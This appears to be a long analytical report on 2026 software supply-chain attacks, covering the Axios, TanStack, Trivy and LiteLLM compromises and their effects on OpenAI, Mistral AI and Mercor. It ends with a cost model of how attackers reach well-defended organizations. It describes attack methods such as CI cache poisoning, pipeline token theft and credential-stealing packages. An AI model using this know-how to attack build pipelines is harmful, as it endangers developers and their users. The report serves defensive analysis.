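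OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, published new builds of its apps under a new certificate, and worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old one. A review of past notarizations found nothing unexpected. OpenAI delayed fully revoking the old certificate until 8 May because doing so could stop people from downloading existing versions of its apps or opening them for the first time. The delay carried some risk, though OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse, and macOS would by default block a fake app newly signed with it. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software.

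OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfiguration with two parts. The first was a floating tag. GitHub Actions, the service that ran the workflow, lets developers use ready-made steps, called actions, written by others. A workflow can pin an action to a hash or refer to it by a tag, a label that its publisher can later attach to different code. OpenAI's workflow used a tag, so the code it ran could change without OpenAI editing the workflow. OpenAI did not explain exactly how this brought in the new version of Axios, but presumably the action installed Axios as a dependency.

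The workflow also had no minimum release age for new packages. The poisoned Axios release was on npm for no more than three hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept it out of the signing process.

Both settings were well known and took little effort to apply. OpenAI's staff could not have stopped the attackers from deceiving Saayman, but they could have controlled how quickly his package reached a machine with access to a signing certificate.

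### How TanStack's own pipeline published the malware

The next attack began only three days after OpenAI finished replacing that certificate. TanStack is a collection of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarizes the project's postmortem, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it in full. The attack depended on three weaknesses, none of which was sufficient alone.

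Anyone can copy a public GitHub repository, edit the copy and ask the maintainers to accept the changes. TanStack had a workflow that automatically built the code in each proposal, which meant running it, to measure how the changes would affect the size of its packages. The attack began when the attacker submitted a proposal containing malicious code and the workflow ran it.

GitHub can hold such checks until a maintainer approves them, and one of TanStack's other checks waited for approval and never received it. The size check used a setting that skips this approval. The author of the size check had recognized some of the danger and tried to limit it to reading the repository, but the restriction did not cover the cache, a shared store of files that workflows reuse to save time.

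The attacker's code put altered files in the cache that the release pipeline would later use. The attacker then replaced the proposal with one that changed nothing and closed it. A maintainer who looked afterward would have seen an empty proposal from a stranger, but the altered files were still in the cache.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted two legitimate changes, each of which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the altered files and ran them. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which npm identifies the pipeline by a temporary token that GitHub issues during a run. This is meant to be safer than keeping a permanent npm password in the pipeline. The malicious code read the token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm. Each run produced one malicious version of every affected package.

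The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the pipeline skipped its normal publishing step and reported a failure. TanStack thought a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. An external researcher reported the packages within about half an hour, before TanStack knew anything was wrong. The maintainers could not withdraw most of the packages themselves, because npm does not let a project remove a package that others depend on. They marked the versions as unsafe and had to ask npm's security staff to take them down, which left the malware available for longer.

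None of the techniques was new. A researcher had described the misuse of the cache in 2024, and the attacker had copied the code for reading the token from a 2025 compromise, including the comment that credited its source. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack admitted that it had been too careless and considered restricting proposals from outsiders. It also pinned the outside actions in its workflows to exact hashes. The workflows had used floating references, as OpenAI's had, although these played no part in the attack on TanStack.

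### Valid provenance on malicious packages

The poisoned packages had valid provenance attestations. Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI* reported that they were the first malicious npm packages whose attestations met SLSA level 3.

The attestations also correctly identified TanStack's repository and release workflow as the source of the packages. The attacker had not modified the publishing workflow, according to *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of security flaws. The attacker also did not need the signing key that level 3 protects, because code running inside the pipeline could take the pipeline's token and publish under its identity.

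Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) observes that these were legitimate releases as far as npm could tell. Strobes, a security vendor, said no provenance checker could have distinguished them from real ones, and added that requiring a second login code would have made no difference because nobody had logged in.

That is true of the checks people use, which verify the repository and workflow a package came from. A stricter check might have found a problem, because the packages came from failed runs in which the step that normally publishes releases never started. TanStack proposed checking for publication from an unexpected step, or going back to short-lived tokens that a person must approve. The second option would give up some of the convenience that made automatic publishing attractive.

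Provenance might have been more useful against the Axios attack, if Axios normally issued attestations, because the attackers published with stolen account credentials. But a company that relies on provenance still depends on the security of the pipelines it trusts, and it usually knows very little about them.

### The second incident at OpenAI

The TanStack malware searched each infected computer for credentials to cloud services, GitHub and npm, and for the keys developers use to log in to servers. It was also a worm that tried to publish infected versions of any other npm packages the victim maintained.

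The attack infected two employees' devices on OpenAI's corporate network. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attacker used these devices to access a limited subset of the internal source-code repositories the two employees could reach. OpenAI confirmed that the attacker took "only limited credential material" from these repositories and no other information or code.

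The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI did not say whether these were among the stolen credentials, only that its signing keys were "impacted". It replaced all the certificates and planned to revoke the old macOS one on 12 June. Mac users had to update their apps for the second time in about a month. The company also isolated the affected devices, ended user sessions, changed all the credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted its code-deployment workflows.

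OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property, altered its software, signed malware with its certificates, or used the stolen credentials to go further. The company reached these findings itself, with help from an outside forensics firm that it did not name. They are fairly specific, and replacing certificates across four platforms is a lot of work to do for show. But OpenAI published them on 13 May, two days after the attack, when an investigation could hardly have been finished, and outsiders have not seen the forensic evidence.

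Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim of the TanStack attack. It published its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) six weeks after the attack, having completed its own investigation in late May and then given Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit. The company reported that the incident was limited to its GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems. The two companies' claims are broadly similar, but a reader has better grounds for believing Grafana Labs' conclusion than one reached within two days.

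OpenAI said the second attack worked because the two infected devices did not yet have new settings that would have prevented the download. After the Axios attack, the company had begun to protect the credentials in its build pipeline more strictly, set a minimum release age for packages, and install software that checked the provenance of new ones, but it was introducing these controls in phases.

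The minimum release age was probably the important control. The TanStack packages had valid attestations, so a provenance check would have accepted them. A rule against installing packages less than a day old would have blocked them if the employees' tools tried to download them within a day of their release.

OpenAI had therefore identified the right fix in April and was still installing it when the next attack came, six weeks after the first. Some delay is understandable, because a large company cannot reconfigure every developer's computer overnight, and a setting that blocks new packages can also break builds or hold up an urgent repair. But when the work takes weeks, the order matters. OpenAI could have begun with the employees whose accounts could reach signing certificates, or moved the certificates out of the source-code repositories first. It has not said how many devices were still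 waiting or how it set the order, so it is hard to tell whether the two employees had a low priority for good reason or whether OpenAI had not considered access to certificates when setting priorities.

### Mistral AI and the code offered for sale

The TanStack compromise was part of a much larger campaign that the attackers called Mini Shai-Hulud. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* counted more than 170 poisoned packages on npm and two on PyPI, with 404 malicious versions in total. The campaign had been going on since 29 April, and the security company Socket suspected TeamPCP of running it, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*.

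Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, was both a victim of the worm and a source of further infections. Customers' programs use Mistral's packages to communicate with its models. At 22:45 UTC on 11 May, less than three and a half hours after the TanStack releases began, malicious versions of three of these packages appeared on npm. According to GitLab, they stayed up until 01:53 the next morning. A malicious version of Mistral's Python package was also available on PyPI for a few hours that night.

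The malicious code in the npm versions could not run because they referred to a file that did not exist, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The Python version worked, at least on Linux, where it began collecting credentials as soon as a program loaded it. Mistral traced the incident to one developer's device and reported no impact on its infrastructure. Clubic reported that the malware could also hide in the settings of two programming tools, Claude Code and VS Code, and restart whenever the developer opened them, in which case uninstalling the package would not have removed it.

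Mistral closed its investigation on 14 May. By then, somebody using TeamPCP's name had gone on a criminal forum to sell what they said were about 450 of the company's private repositories. They wanted $25,000 from a single buyer and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* listed some of the file names, which suggested code for training, adjusting and running models, as well as business projects. One name seemed to refer to a tender involving the drug company Pfizer. The forum post included no samples, and nobody had verified the claim.

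Mistral soon confirmed part of it. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* cited a statement the company gave to another outlet, which said the attackers had compromised "a codebase management system". Mistral said the affected data was not part of its core code and its hosted services, user data, and research and testing environments were unharmed. A spokesperson told French newspapers that the intruders had reached only non-critical repositories. According to Clubic, the attackers had by then sent an extract from one repository, containing code for managing customers, subscriptions and billing.

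If the repositories were kept on an outside service such as GitHub, these statements are compatible with Mistral's earlier claim that its infrastructure was unaffected. Still, a customer who read only the advisory would not have learned that anyone had accessed the company's private code. It is harder to judge whether the stolen repositories were important, because Mistral had reason to call them non-critical and the sellers had reason to choose impressive file names for their advertisement. The low, negotiable price somewhat supports Mistral's account. The sellers did not claim to have any model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the data they did claim to have, about five gigabytes, is too little to hold a large model's weights.

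On 17 September 2026, another forum post offered Mistral's source code for sale. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that the company denied any breach of its systems. A few days later, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the material closely resembled what the attackers had taken in May. If it was the same code, Mistral's denial was accurate, and copies from one developer's infected device were still for sale four months after the company closed its investigation.

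## LiteLLM and Mercor: reaching AI labs through a supplier's dependency

Seven weeks before the TanStack attack, a chain of compromises reached Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 attackers compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner, and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a program that connects other software to AI models. They then released malicious versions of LiteLLM, and Mercor confirmed that it was affected. As at 3CX, one compromised program led to another, but this time the attackers could put a lab's information at risk without running any code at the lab.

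### A poisoned security scanner

Trivy checks programs for known security flaws, and developers often run it automatically in their build pipelines. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, traces the attack to late February, when intruders exploited a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub Actions and stole a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the intruders kept their access.

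On 19 March they used it to publish a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also moved all but one of the version tags of the GitHub action that runs Trivy in other people's pipelines to malicious code. Pipelines that used the action then ran the malware unless they used the remaining tag or had pinned the action to a hash.

The attackers disguised each altered version by copying the author, date and description of the original. A close look would have exposed the forgery, because changes dated 2021 were built on code from March 2026. The malware ran first and sent off any passwords and keys it could find. The genuine scan then ran and gave users the results they expected, so few had a reason to look.

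The Trivy team found the attack after about three hours. Aqua Security says the malicious scanner was available for about 3 hours and 20 minutes and the altered action for almost 12 hours. The company twice wrongly thought it had shut the attackers out, and on 22 March they came back, published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub and made some of its internal repositories public.

The company found no sign that the attack had affected its commercial products. It builds them in a separate system and adopts changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. The delay has much the same effect as a minimum release age.

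The malware contained a label naming TeamPCP, the criminal group that researchers later suspected of the TanStack attack. Aqua Security said the label could be a false flag but thought the attribution plausible, because the code and methods resembled the group's earlier work. Trivy was one of several targets. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, who said the group's month-long campaign had crossed five software ecosystems, including npm, Docker Hub and PyPI. He thought the group was choosing tools because they run close to valuable credentials.

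### Why LiteLLM holds so many keys

A company that uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has a secret key for its account with each provider. LiteLLM lets the company's developers use all of these models through a single interface. The company can also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a central server that stores the keys and forwards requests from the company's other programs, so those programs don't need provider keys of their own.

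*LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, an analysis by the security company NetSPI, calls such gateways "credential aggregation points". Keeping many keys in one place makes a gateway both convenient and dangerous. An attacker who steals the keys can run models at the victim's expense, and one who controls the gateway may also be able to read employees' prompts and the models' responses. Six days before the March attack, LiteLLM (2026) reported a bug that could copy keys into the gateway's logs in plain text.

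LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy to scan for security flaws. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the explanation that the project's chief executive and chief technology officer had reached three days after the attack. The pipeline had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so it ran a poisoned one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read the permanent passwords for publishing LiteLLM, even though it did not need them.

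LiteLLM presented this explanation as its current understanding and had hired Mandiant to confirm the source. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) supports the explanation, crediting Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, with connecting LiteLLM's pipeline to the Trivy attack. If the explanation is right, LiteLLM could have prevented the theft by pinning Trivy to a hash or by keeping its publishing passwords away from the scanning step. Replacing permanent passwords with temporary ones would have been less reliable, since the TanStack attacker later stole a temporary token and used it before it expired.

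### About 40 minutes on PyPI

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, five days after they poisoned Trivy. They added version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The second version was worse because its malware ran whenever Python started on the computer, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The project's public source code did not contain the malware from either version.

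LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), a timeline by the security company Integrity360, puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since Integrity360 also says researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, when LiteLLM's 40 minutes would already have been over.

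LiteLLM's figure is probably better because the project worked with PyPI on the removal, though it had an interest in reporting a short window. The project was more cautious when advising users, telling anyone who had installed or upgraded LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 that the attack might have affected them. That period is safer to use when looking for infections.

As with xz, a programming mistake exposed the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a user named McMahon found his computer running out of memory soon after Python started. The malware launched Python to do its work, and each launch started the malware again, until the machine stopped responding.

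FutureSearch, which was the first to report the problem to PyPI, published McMahon's findings on its website. Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the discussion on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and the attackers used a maintainer's account to close it. A week later, the Axios attackers tried to suppress users' reports in a similar way.

Developers were exposed if they installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or if another program they used installed it that way. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image pinned its dependencies.

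### What happened at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce data for training AI models. On 2 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a security breach. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack and said outside investigators were examining the incident. It did not say what the intruders had taken.

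Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that the gang got well inside the company's systems, but not how much data it took. The gang had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim.

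It is also unclear how Lapsus$ obtained the data. Researchers at Wiz thought that TeamPCP had recently begun working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. TeamPCP may therefore have given Lapsus$ credentials that the LiteLLM malware had stolen from Mercor, and Lapsus$ may have used them to copy the data. That is a reasonable guess, but the public evidence that the malware stole Mercor's credentials is much stronger than the evidence that Lapsus$ used them to copy the data.

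The claims about the AI labs are weaker still. Online reports said the breach might have exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, but Nolan described these reports as unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor, which shows that it took the risk seriously but not that it had lost anything, since a customer might sensibly stop sending material to a supplier until it knew what the intruders had seen.

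If the reports are true, the material could be useful to a competitor. The tasks a lab orders from specialists and its instructions for judging their answers would suggest which abilities it is trying to improve and how. Even a lab that guards its own network very well can lose this information, because the supplier needs a copy to do the work.

There is no public evidence that anyone used the breach to enter a lab's network or reach model weights. A company that supplies training data has no obvious need to hold its customers' weights, so four terabytes from Mercor would be far less alarming than the same amount from a lab. A supplier's files might still include a login to a customer's system, but nothing public suggests that an intruder found one at Mercor.

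TeamPCP distributed malware that stole credentials from anyone who installed LiteLLM, and could decide afterward which victims were worth pursuing, so it probably did not set out to reach the labs. The SolarWinds intruders also chose among thousands of recipients, but they had spent more than a year preparing, while TeamPCP took about a month to get from the first token stolen from Trivy to LiteLLM's users.

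### Credentials that outlast the package

Removing the malicious versions from PyPI could stop new infections, but it could not recover the credentials the attackers already had. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), in August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analyzed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce.

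That number fits Mercor's remark about thousands of companies. But a company's domain could appear in the archive because of a single file on one employee's computer, so the number is not a count of break-ins. The danger to each company depends on what the attackers took from it and whether it has since replaced any stolen credentials.

Nolan suggested that Mercor might be an early case in a longer wave of extortion, because TeamPCP had said it wanted to work with ransomware groups against the affected companies. In a precedent from 2023, the Cl0p gang exploited a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, and its extortion attempts went on for months.

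### The second LiteLLM compromise

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a report in a German trade magazine, describes how LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. The project signed its Docker images and used trusted publishing instead of stored PyPI passwords. Only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could publish a release. On 21 October 2026, the pipeline nevertheless built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

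LiteLLM at first suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and found GitHub tokens in an internal server's logs, but it corrected this account two days later. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) summarizes the corrected version, in which the incident began on 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to its Agent Platform, a system for running AI agents, in a public repository. Its staff soon noticed, removed the key from view and marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

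On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave access to every repository, far more than the agents needed. The attacker used the token the same day to steal tokens from two engineers who could approve changes to LiteLLM.

Earlier in the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule to ship fixes more often. Any two engineers could now publish a release, with one starting it and the other approving it. Requiring two people guards against one careless or dishonest employee, but the attacker controlled more than one account and used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The attacker had waited 11 days and may have been watching for such an opportunity, although the timing could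 also be a coincidence.

The attacker made the pipeline take its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real one, BerriAI/litellm. According to Help Net Security, the build records for the Docker image listed the false repository. An automatic comparison with the expected name could have caught the malicious image, though a person might well have overlooked the extra hyphen. The same check would not have helped at TanStack, where the provenance records listed the right repository.

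PyPI offered the malicious version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and some of LiteLLM's Docker tags pointed to malicious images until 14:20. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) puts downloads from PyPI at about 49,000. The number of victims is probably smaller, because an automated build can download the same package many times. After the March attack, NetSPI had suggested that customers consider the official Docker image, which was safe at the time. In October, anyone who fetched the latest image during those two and a half hours received the malware.

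This time the malware also looked for the login files of AI coding tools, including Codex and Claude, and tried to copy the provider keys from LiteLLM gateways' databases. Researchers did not know whether the malware had succeeded at any particular company. Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, partly to see whether the credentials gave access to AI models. Criminals use such access to run models at somebody else's expense, a practice known as "LLMjacking". Even for the earliest victims, the tests began after 16:00, by which time the malicious package and images were gone.

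### Whether the two attacks are connected

TeamPCP may have attacked LiteLLM again in October, but the public evidence does not connect that attack with the one in March. LiteLLM called the October attacker unknown. It said the attack began with a key that it had leaked two months after the March attack, so the attacker did not need anything TeamPCP had stolen. Both malicious releases ran automatically when Python started and collected cloud credentials, but another group could have copied the March malware from researchers' detailed descriptions.

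Similar mistakes let the attackers in at Aqua Security in March and LiteLLM in May. Both companies knew that outsiders might have their credentials, but failed to revoke at least one that still worked. After the October attack, LiteLLM said it was revoking every token for its internal systems and outside platforms. This is disruptive, but staff no longer have to guess which tokens a thief has seen.

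## What the cases show about reaching well-defended organizations

The table compares seven of the cases. Preparation runs from the attackers' first known step to the malicious release.

| Case | What the attackers corrupted or abused | Attacker | Preparation | Recipients | Victims pursued | How it came to light | Entry into hardened organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Orion's build server | Russia's SVR | More than a year | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 | FireEye looked into an odd phone registration | FireEye and several US agencies; the intruders took FireEye's testing tools and reached agency email |
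| Kaseya, 2021 | Service providers' VSA servers | REvil affiliate | Unknown | Fewer than 60 providers, and 800 to 1,500 or more of their clients | All of them | Ransomware locked victims' files | None known |
| 3CX, 2023 | Build servers for the desktop app, by way of X_TRADER | North Korean group | Four months to nearly a year | Unknown, perhaps hundreds of thousands | Fewer than ten machines known | Customers' security products raised alarms | Possibly some cryptocurrency companies; no known losses |
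| xz utils, 2024 | The project's releases, by becoming a maintainer | Unknown, probably a state | More than two years | Users of Linux test versions | None known | An engineer looked into slow logins | None known |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing passwords, apparently stolen through Trivy | TeamPCP | About a month | Unknown; the stolen files point to 2,488 corporate domains | Mercor, perhaps others | The malware froze a user's computer | No AI lab known, but Mercor held data for several |
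| Axios, March 2026 | A maintainer's npm account | North Korean group | About two weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Users reported it within the hour | OpenAI: the malware ran in its Mac signing workflow |
| TanStack, May 2026 | The project's release pipeline | Probably TeamPCP | Hours, for TanStack itself | Unknown | Any machine that held credentials | An outside researcher reported it within about half an hour | OpenAI: two employees' devices and some internal repositories. Mistral AI: private code repositories |

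The counts of recipients and victims use different units (SolarWinds counted customers, Kaspersky counted machines, and Hudson Rock counted internet domains), so dividing one column by the other would be misleading. The last column is more informative, showing that attackers got into well-defended organizations after preparation that ranged from a few weeks or less to more than a year.

### Why a supplier can be the cheaper way in

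An attacker who wants something inside a hardened organization can attack it directly, at some cost in money, time and risk of exposure. The attacker can also compromise a supplier and then pay for onward movement, the work of getting from the point of entry to the asset. A sensible attacker takes the cheaper path, so

cost of reaching the asset = the smaller of (direct cost) and (supplier cost + onward cost).

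Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct attack takes 100 units of effort, compromising the supplier takes 20, and moving onward from there takes 15. The attacker goes through the supplier, for a total of 35. If the organization doubles its direct defenses, a direct attack takes 200, but the supplier route still takes 35. If the organization instead makes onward movement take 90, the supplier route takes 110, and the direct attack, at 100, becomes the easier option.

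The last step assumes that the new defenses slow only intruders who arrive through software. Some do, such as a rule that a monitoring server may contact only the machines it monitors, but others slow every intruder. If the direct attacker also faces the extra 75, the direct path costs 175 and the supplier path, at 110, is still cheaper. In both cases, the attacker's cost roughly triples, whereas doubling the direct defenses did not change it.

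A large organization has hundreds of suppliers, and the attacker needs only the one that takes the least combined effort to compromise and then move onward from. Moving onward is easier when the compromised software runs close to valuable passwords, as Trivy and LiteLLM do.

The attacker can also spread the cost of compromising one supplier over many victims. Suppose that corrupting a vendor's build costs 500 and reaching each target through it costs another 15. For one target, the total is 515, compared with 100 for a direct attack. For a hundred targets, the total falls to 20 each. This is probably the best explanation of why the SVR spent so long on SolarWinds. The SVR also used other ways in, as one would expect of an attacker who takes the cheapest path to each victim.

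AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* makes a similar argument about thieves. A group that poisons a few very popular packages gains potential access to thousands of organizations at once, which AWS calls far more efficient than attacking them one at a time. The article cites Wiz's estimate that the September 2025 compromise of debug and chalk, two JavaScript packages, affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

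AWS gives no figures for what the attacks cost the group or earned it. The estimate covers how far the packages spread, and moving further into each company they wanted to rob would still have added to the thieves' costs. Nobody has measured the costs in the formula for any real attack. The formula is useful for seeing which defenses could change an attacker's choice, but not for deciding how much an organization should spend on them.

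### Aiming at one organization or choosing among many

The supplier path is less attractive to an attacker who wants one particular organization, because that organization has to install the malicious release. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it does so before somebody removes the release, the attacker should expect to need ten attempts at 20 each, plus 15 for onward movement. The total is 215, compared with 100 for a direct attack. An attacker with a single target therefore needs a supplier that the target is certain to use, or a release that goes unnoticed long enough for the target to install it.

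The clearest example of deliberate targeting is the $1.4 billion cryptocurrency theft, in which North Korean intruders altered one customer's software. The attempts to attack 16 organizations through ConnectWise also look deliberate. Most of the 16 did not use ConnectWise.

None of the seven cases in the table was clearly aimed at one organization. The CCleaner, SolarWinds and 3CX attackers released their malware widely and then chose a few recipients to pursue, which the CCleaner attackers did using a list of technology companies. The xz attackers could have done the same if their backdoor had reached stable versions of Linux. TeamPCP's malware took credentials from every machine it could, leaving the choice of victims until later. The Axios attackers may have had a similar plan, but their intended targets are unknown. The affiliate behind the Kaseya attack was less selective and sent ransomware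 to the clients of every provider it had breached.

After the TanStack attack, OpenAI said that attackers were increasingly targeting shared dependencies and development tools "rather than any single company". This explanation fits the evidence, though OpenAI had some reason to prefer it, because being caught in a general wave of attacks is less embarrassing than being singled out and breached. A security team that considers only who would make the effort to attack its company will miss attackers who first think about the company when they receive its stolen credentials.

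Wide release increases the attacker's risk of detection, because every additional recipient might notice something. Outsiders now often find malicious packages within minutes. On 17 November 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. The attackers uploaded another version two minutes later, which lasted about eight minutes. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) credits three supply-chain security companies with catching the malware.

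In October, a malicious version of a package from Tensorlake, which runs AI agents in isolated environments, was available for about 11 minutes before researchers detected it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 every 11 minutes. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads for the Microsoft package. Few organizations could have installed either, so an attacker targeting a particular organization would probably have failed to reach it.

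A very popular package can reach many machines quickly. Axios's main release line usually gets about 1.8 million downloads in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been of an older version, and one machine can download a package many times, but even a small fraction of 1.8 million would be many machines.

Attackers can also try to stay hidden for longer. SUNBURST went undetected for more than eight months partly because it did so little on most of the servers it reached. AWS describes newer methods with the same aim. Attackers split a malicious program among several packages that each look harmless, or publish a clean package that later fetches instructions from a server they control. Some malware checks for a plausible user name, local files and other signs of a real developer's computer before it acts. If these methods work well, the attacks that researchers catch within minutes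 may mostly be the careless ones.

### Whether to rank attackers by skill

Security planners often rank attackers by skill and budget, from amateurs up to intelligence services, and decide which ranks they must keep out. The security levels proposed for protecting model weights work this way. Planners who use such a ranking assume that a defense strong enough to stop one group will also stop every group below it.

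The cases give some reason to think that attackers don't need a state's resources to reach a well-defended organization. A Russian intelligence service, a ransomware gang, several North Korean groups and TeamPCP all abused software or suppliers that their victims trusted, but the effort and resources they needed differed widely. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* names TeamPCP as the TanStack attacker, which Socket had only suspected. If that is right, a criminal group got into some of OpenAI's internal repositories with techniques that other people had already published. OpenAI's defenses may well be good enough to stop such a group from breaking in directly, but the group got in through compromised software instead.

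The time attackers spend on one victim is also a poor guide to their skill. The Axios attackers spent about two weeks on theirs, but AWS thinks they had been practicing for at least a year. AWS attributes the Axios attack and three earlier ones to a single North Korean group, known as Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff among other names. The group put a malicious file in a package called typo-crypto in March 2025. AWS believes this was a test for the larger attacks, because few people downloaded the package. The group then deceived maintainers to compromise debug and chalk in September 2025 and Axios the following March.

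AWS has "medium confidence" in this attribution, citing poisoned packages, scripts that run on installation, reused code and similar servers controlling the malware. Many unrelated attackers poison packages and use installation scripts, so the code and servers are better evidence. AWS published a server address and file fingerprints for typo-crypto, which outsiders can check, but its account has no comparable details for debug and chalk. The link to Axios has some outside support, since SC Media noted that UNC1069, the group Google blamed, overlaps with Sapphire Sleet.

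If AWS is right, the four attackers who each seemed to have found an easy method were one group that improved with practice. That supports ranking, since experience mattered. But it also suggests that a group can move up quickly, since only a year passed between the test on typo-crypto and the attack that reached OpenAI's signing workflow. AWS adds that generative AI now lets attackers produce convincing code, documentation and invented maintainers in quantity, which should make the early steps easier for newcomers.

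Someone who favors ranking can reply that getting into an organization is not the same as stealing its best-guarded asset. As far as OpenAI could tell, the TanStack attackers took some credentials and went no further, whereas the SVR spent months inside FireEye and stole the company's testing tools.

In the formula, this means skill mainly affects the effort of moving onward. Suppose compromising a supplier takes 20 units of effort for everyone, but moving onward takes an expert 15 and a clumsy intruder 150. The expert needs 35 units in total and the clumsy intruder 170. The clumsy intruder can still get in with 20, and may find something worth having near the point of entry, but probably won't reach the assets the organization guards most closely.

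Intruders can also divide the work. A group that is good at getting in can sell or give its access to one that is good at moving around inside, so a skilled intruder may follow an entry that took little effort. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the median time between one group's first access and its hand-off to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The short times mostly reflect ransomware partners who had arranged the hand-off beforehand. Mandiant does not tie them to poisoned packages, but Wiz suspected a similar partnership between TeamPCP and Lapsus$, the gang that claimed to have Mercor's data.

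Ranking attackers by capability is therefore still useful for deciding how well to guard an asset against someone already inside, but much less so for predicting who will get inside. An organization that plans against intelligence services should not assume that less capable groups will fail to get in.

### How often intrusions begin with a supplier

Published figures for the share of breaches involving third parties range from about 5 percent to almost half, depending mainly on what counts as involvement. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and found third-party involvement in 48 percent of them, up from about 30 percent the year before.

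Verizon's category is very broad. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that Alex Pinto, who leads the study, said the previous edition's number included flaws in vendors' software because a company's choice of vendor affects whether it is vulnerable. The blog post *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026) lists the three kinds of case that the new edition counts: an attacker exploits a product the victim uses, steals the victim's data from a vendor that stores it, or enters through a vendor connected to the victim's network. The first group would include an ordinary break-in through an unpatched server, even though nobody abused the vendor's position to carry it out.

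Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which an intruder uses access to one organization's accounts or systems to get into another. Such cases made up 5 percent of the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the intruder got in. Mandiant lists software supply-chain compromise separately, among less common routes such as password guessing and attacks on web databases. Those routes seem to make up its "other" category, at 13 percent. If so, the two kinds of supplier attack together account for between 5 and 18 percent of those intrusions.

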